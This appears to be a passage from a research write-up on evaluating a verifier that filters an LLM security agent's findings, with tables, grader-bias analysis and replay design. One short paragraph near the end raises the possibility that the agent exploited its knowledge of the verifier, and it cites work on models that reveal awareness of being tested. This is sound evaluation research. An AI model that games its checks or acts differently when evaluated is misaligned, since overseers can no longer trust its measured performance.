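The finding that the model matters more than the code doesn't hold for all systems. Afoud and Wu ran a pilot with a small model that answered questions by searching documents. Coded checks led to eight of the nine corrections, and a model judge to one. Their agent often failed in ways that code can detect, such as giving an empty answer, and the judge was the same small model that had done the work. The pilot also had a confound, because the versions with verification included code that stopped the agent from repeating an action. That code alone might explain why those versions finished their tasks. When a model took over the coded decision rules in *FactReview*,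 the system accepted more flawed claims and found fewer of the known issues (71.3% instead of 76.4%). The security agent's false findings were usually well formed, and deciding whether the evidence supported them took judgement.

### The true findings it lost

The grader examined all 561 candidate findings from the factorial study, including the 34 that the system had suppressed, without knowing which were which. For the ten runs with both components, the published counts and rates imply this table:

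| Grader's judgement | Candidates | Suppressed | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 81 | 5 | 76 |
| False | 62 | 14 | 48 |

The full design had a true acceptance rate of 94% and a false acceptance rate of 77%, as those terms were used for the software team's verifier, so it blocked fewer than a quarter of the false findings. It raised precision among these candidates from 56.6% to 61.3% and lost one true finding for every 2.8 false ones it stopped. Filtering was therefore worthwhile if a false finding did more than 0.36 times as much harm as a true one did good. That is a modest requirement if each false finding takes a specialist an hour to dismiss, but losing a single true finding could matter a great deal if it described a serious weakness.

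The design kept 76 of 81 true findings (93.8%), but it failed its non-inferiority requirement because the lower 95% bound was 87.5%, below the 90% floor. It could have lost at most three findings and still passed. One of the five losses occurred because a redaction step had hidden a detail that the verifier was required to quote. Fixing that step would still have left four losses, one more than the requirement allowed.

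If the true rate is 93.8%, a study would need about 330 true findings, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of meeting the requirement. Even that may be too few because the findings aren't independent. The agent found many of the same weaknesses repeatedly across runs.

These losses did not show up in recall. Median recall was the same in all four arms, at 15.8% on Juice Shop and 57.1% on VAmPI, and recall met the one-item margin that Moutesidis had set in advance. A run can lose a true finding without any change in recall if the finding isn't on the reference list or if another finding duplicates it. On the same 40 runs, the full design met the requirement for recall but failed the one for true findings, so a study with only the recall requirement would have reported no loss.

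### Graders from the same family

The agent in the factorial study ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and a Claude Opus model graded its findings. The 20-run study also used a grader from the same family as the agent. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such pairings with four families of open models. They kept the answers the same and changed the judge, so that better answers couldn't be mistaken for favouritism. Support for an answer was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it.

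That kind of favouritism would not by itself produce a difference between Moutesidis's arms, because Claude models wrote the findings in all of them. Shared mistakes between the grader and the verifier would be a bigger problem, because they would make the filter look better than it is. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models accept wrong solutions more readily when the solver's answers resemble their own, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that shared errors are also more common among accurate models.

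The table shows that this grader disagreed with some of the verdicts, calling 48 of the 124 shipped findings false and five of the 19 suppressed ones true. The two models may still share some mistakes, such as accepting the same unconvincing proof, and only an independent grader can reveal those. Moutesidis has prepared the same blinded findings for people to grade and treats the precision figures as provisional until they do. The counts of suppressed findings don't depend on any grader.

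### One application that could show a difference

On VAmPI, nearly every finding was true in all four arms, so the verifier had almost no false findings to remove. The VAmPI runs could still show whether true findings were lost, but the precision comparison depends on Juice Shop alone, with five runs per arm.

In the 20-run study, too, every run repeated the same case, so a company can't use the significant difference in precision to predict how the verifier would perform on its own website.

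Moutesidis saw no sign that the agent exploited the sentence about the verifier in its prompt, but he could not rule it out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned being tested. Moutesidis handled the rules better in the factorial study, where code outside the agent switched them on or off without changing the agent's instructions, and the log recorded which policy applied to each verdict.

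### What frozen drafts would have added

The factorial study incidentally measures its own noise. The governor suppressed nothing, and the agent couldn't see whether the rules were on, so the arm with neither component and the arm with rules alone should have had almost the same precision. Their medians on Juice Shop were 40.0% and 31.2%, respectively. The four findings that built-in checks suppressed are too few to explain this 8.8-point gap, so most of it probably came from the agent finding different things in different runs. The gap is three quarters as large as the 11.8-point effect in the 20-run study, although medians of five runs are noisier than medians of ten.

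Moutesidis could have avoided this noise with frozen-draft replay. He already had 561 graded candidates and could have run each one through all four combinations with the same evidence. The results would show directly which findings the verifier suppressed, which the rules changed, and whether the rules altered the outcome only when there was a verdict. Repeating the verifier's call on each finding would show how often its verdict changed. A second replay with the redacted detail restored would show whether redaction caused other losses.

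The replay would need candidates saved before any check could change or discard them. In one case, the agent noticed that a finding lacked proof and resubmitted it with the proof attached. The duplicate filter kept the version without proof and logged the new one as an ordinary duplicate. A replay based on the stored findings would have tested the verifier on the unproven version and counted its rejection as an error, even though the agent had already corrected the finding.

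Moutesidis would still need the end-to-end runs to learn whether the agent gathers better evidence when it expects a check. He could compare the candidates from runs with and without the verifier before any filtering. If they were equally good, the verifier's effect would come from its verdicts alone, and he could spend the money for further runs on new applications instead of more repeats on Juice Shop.
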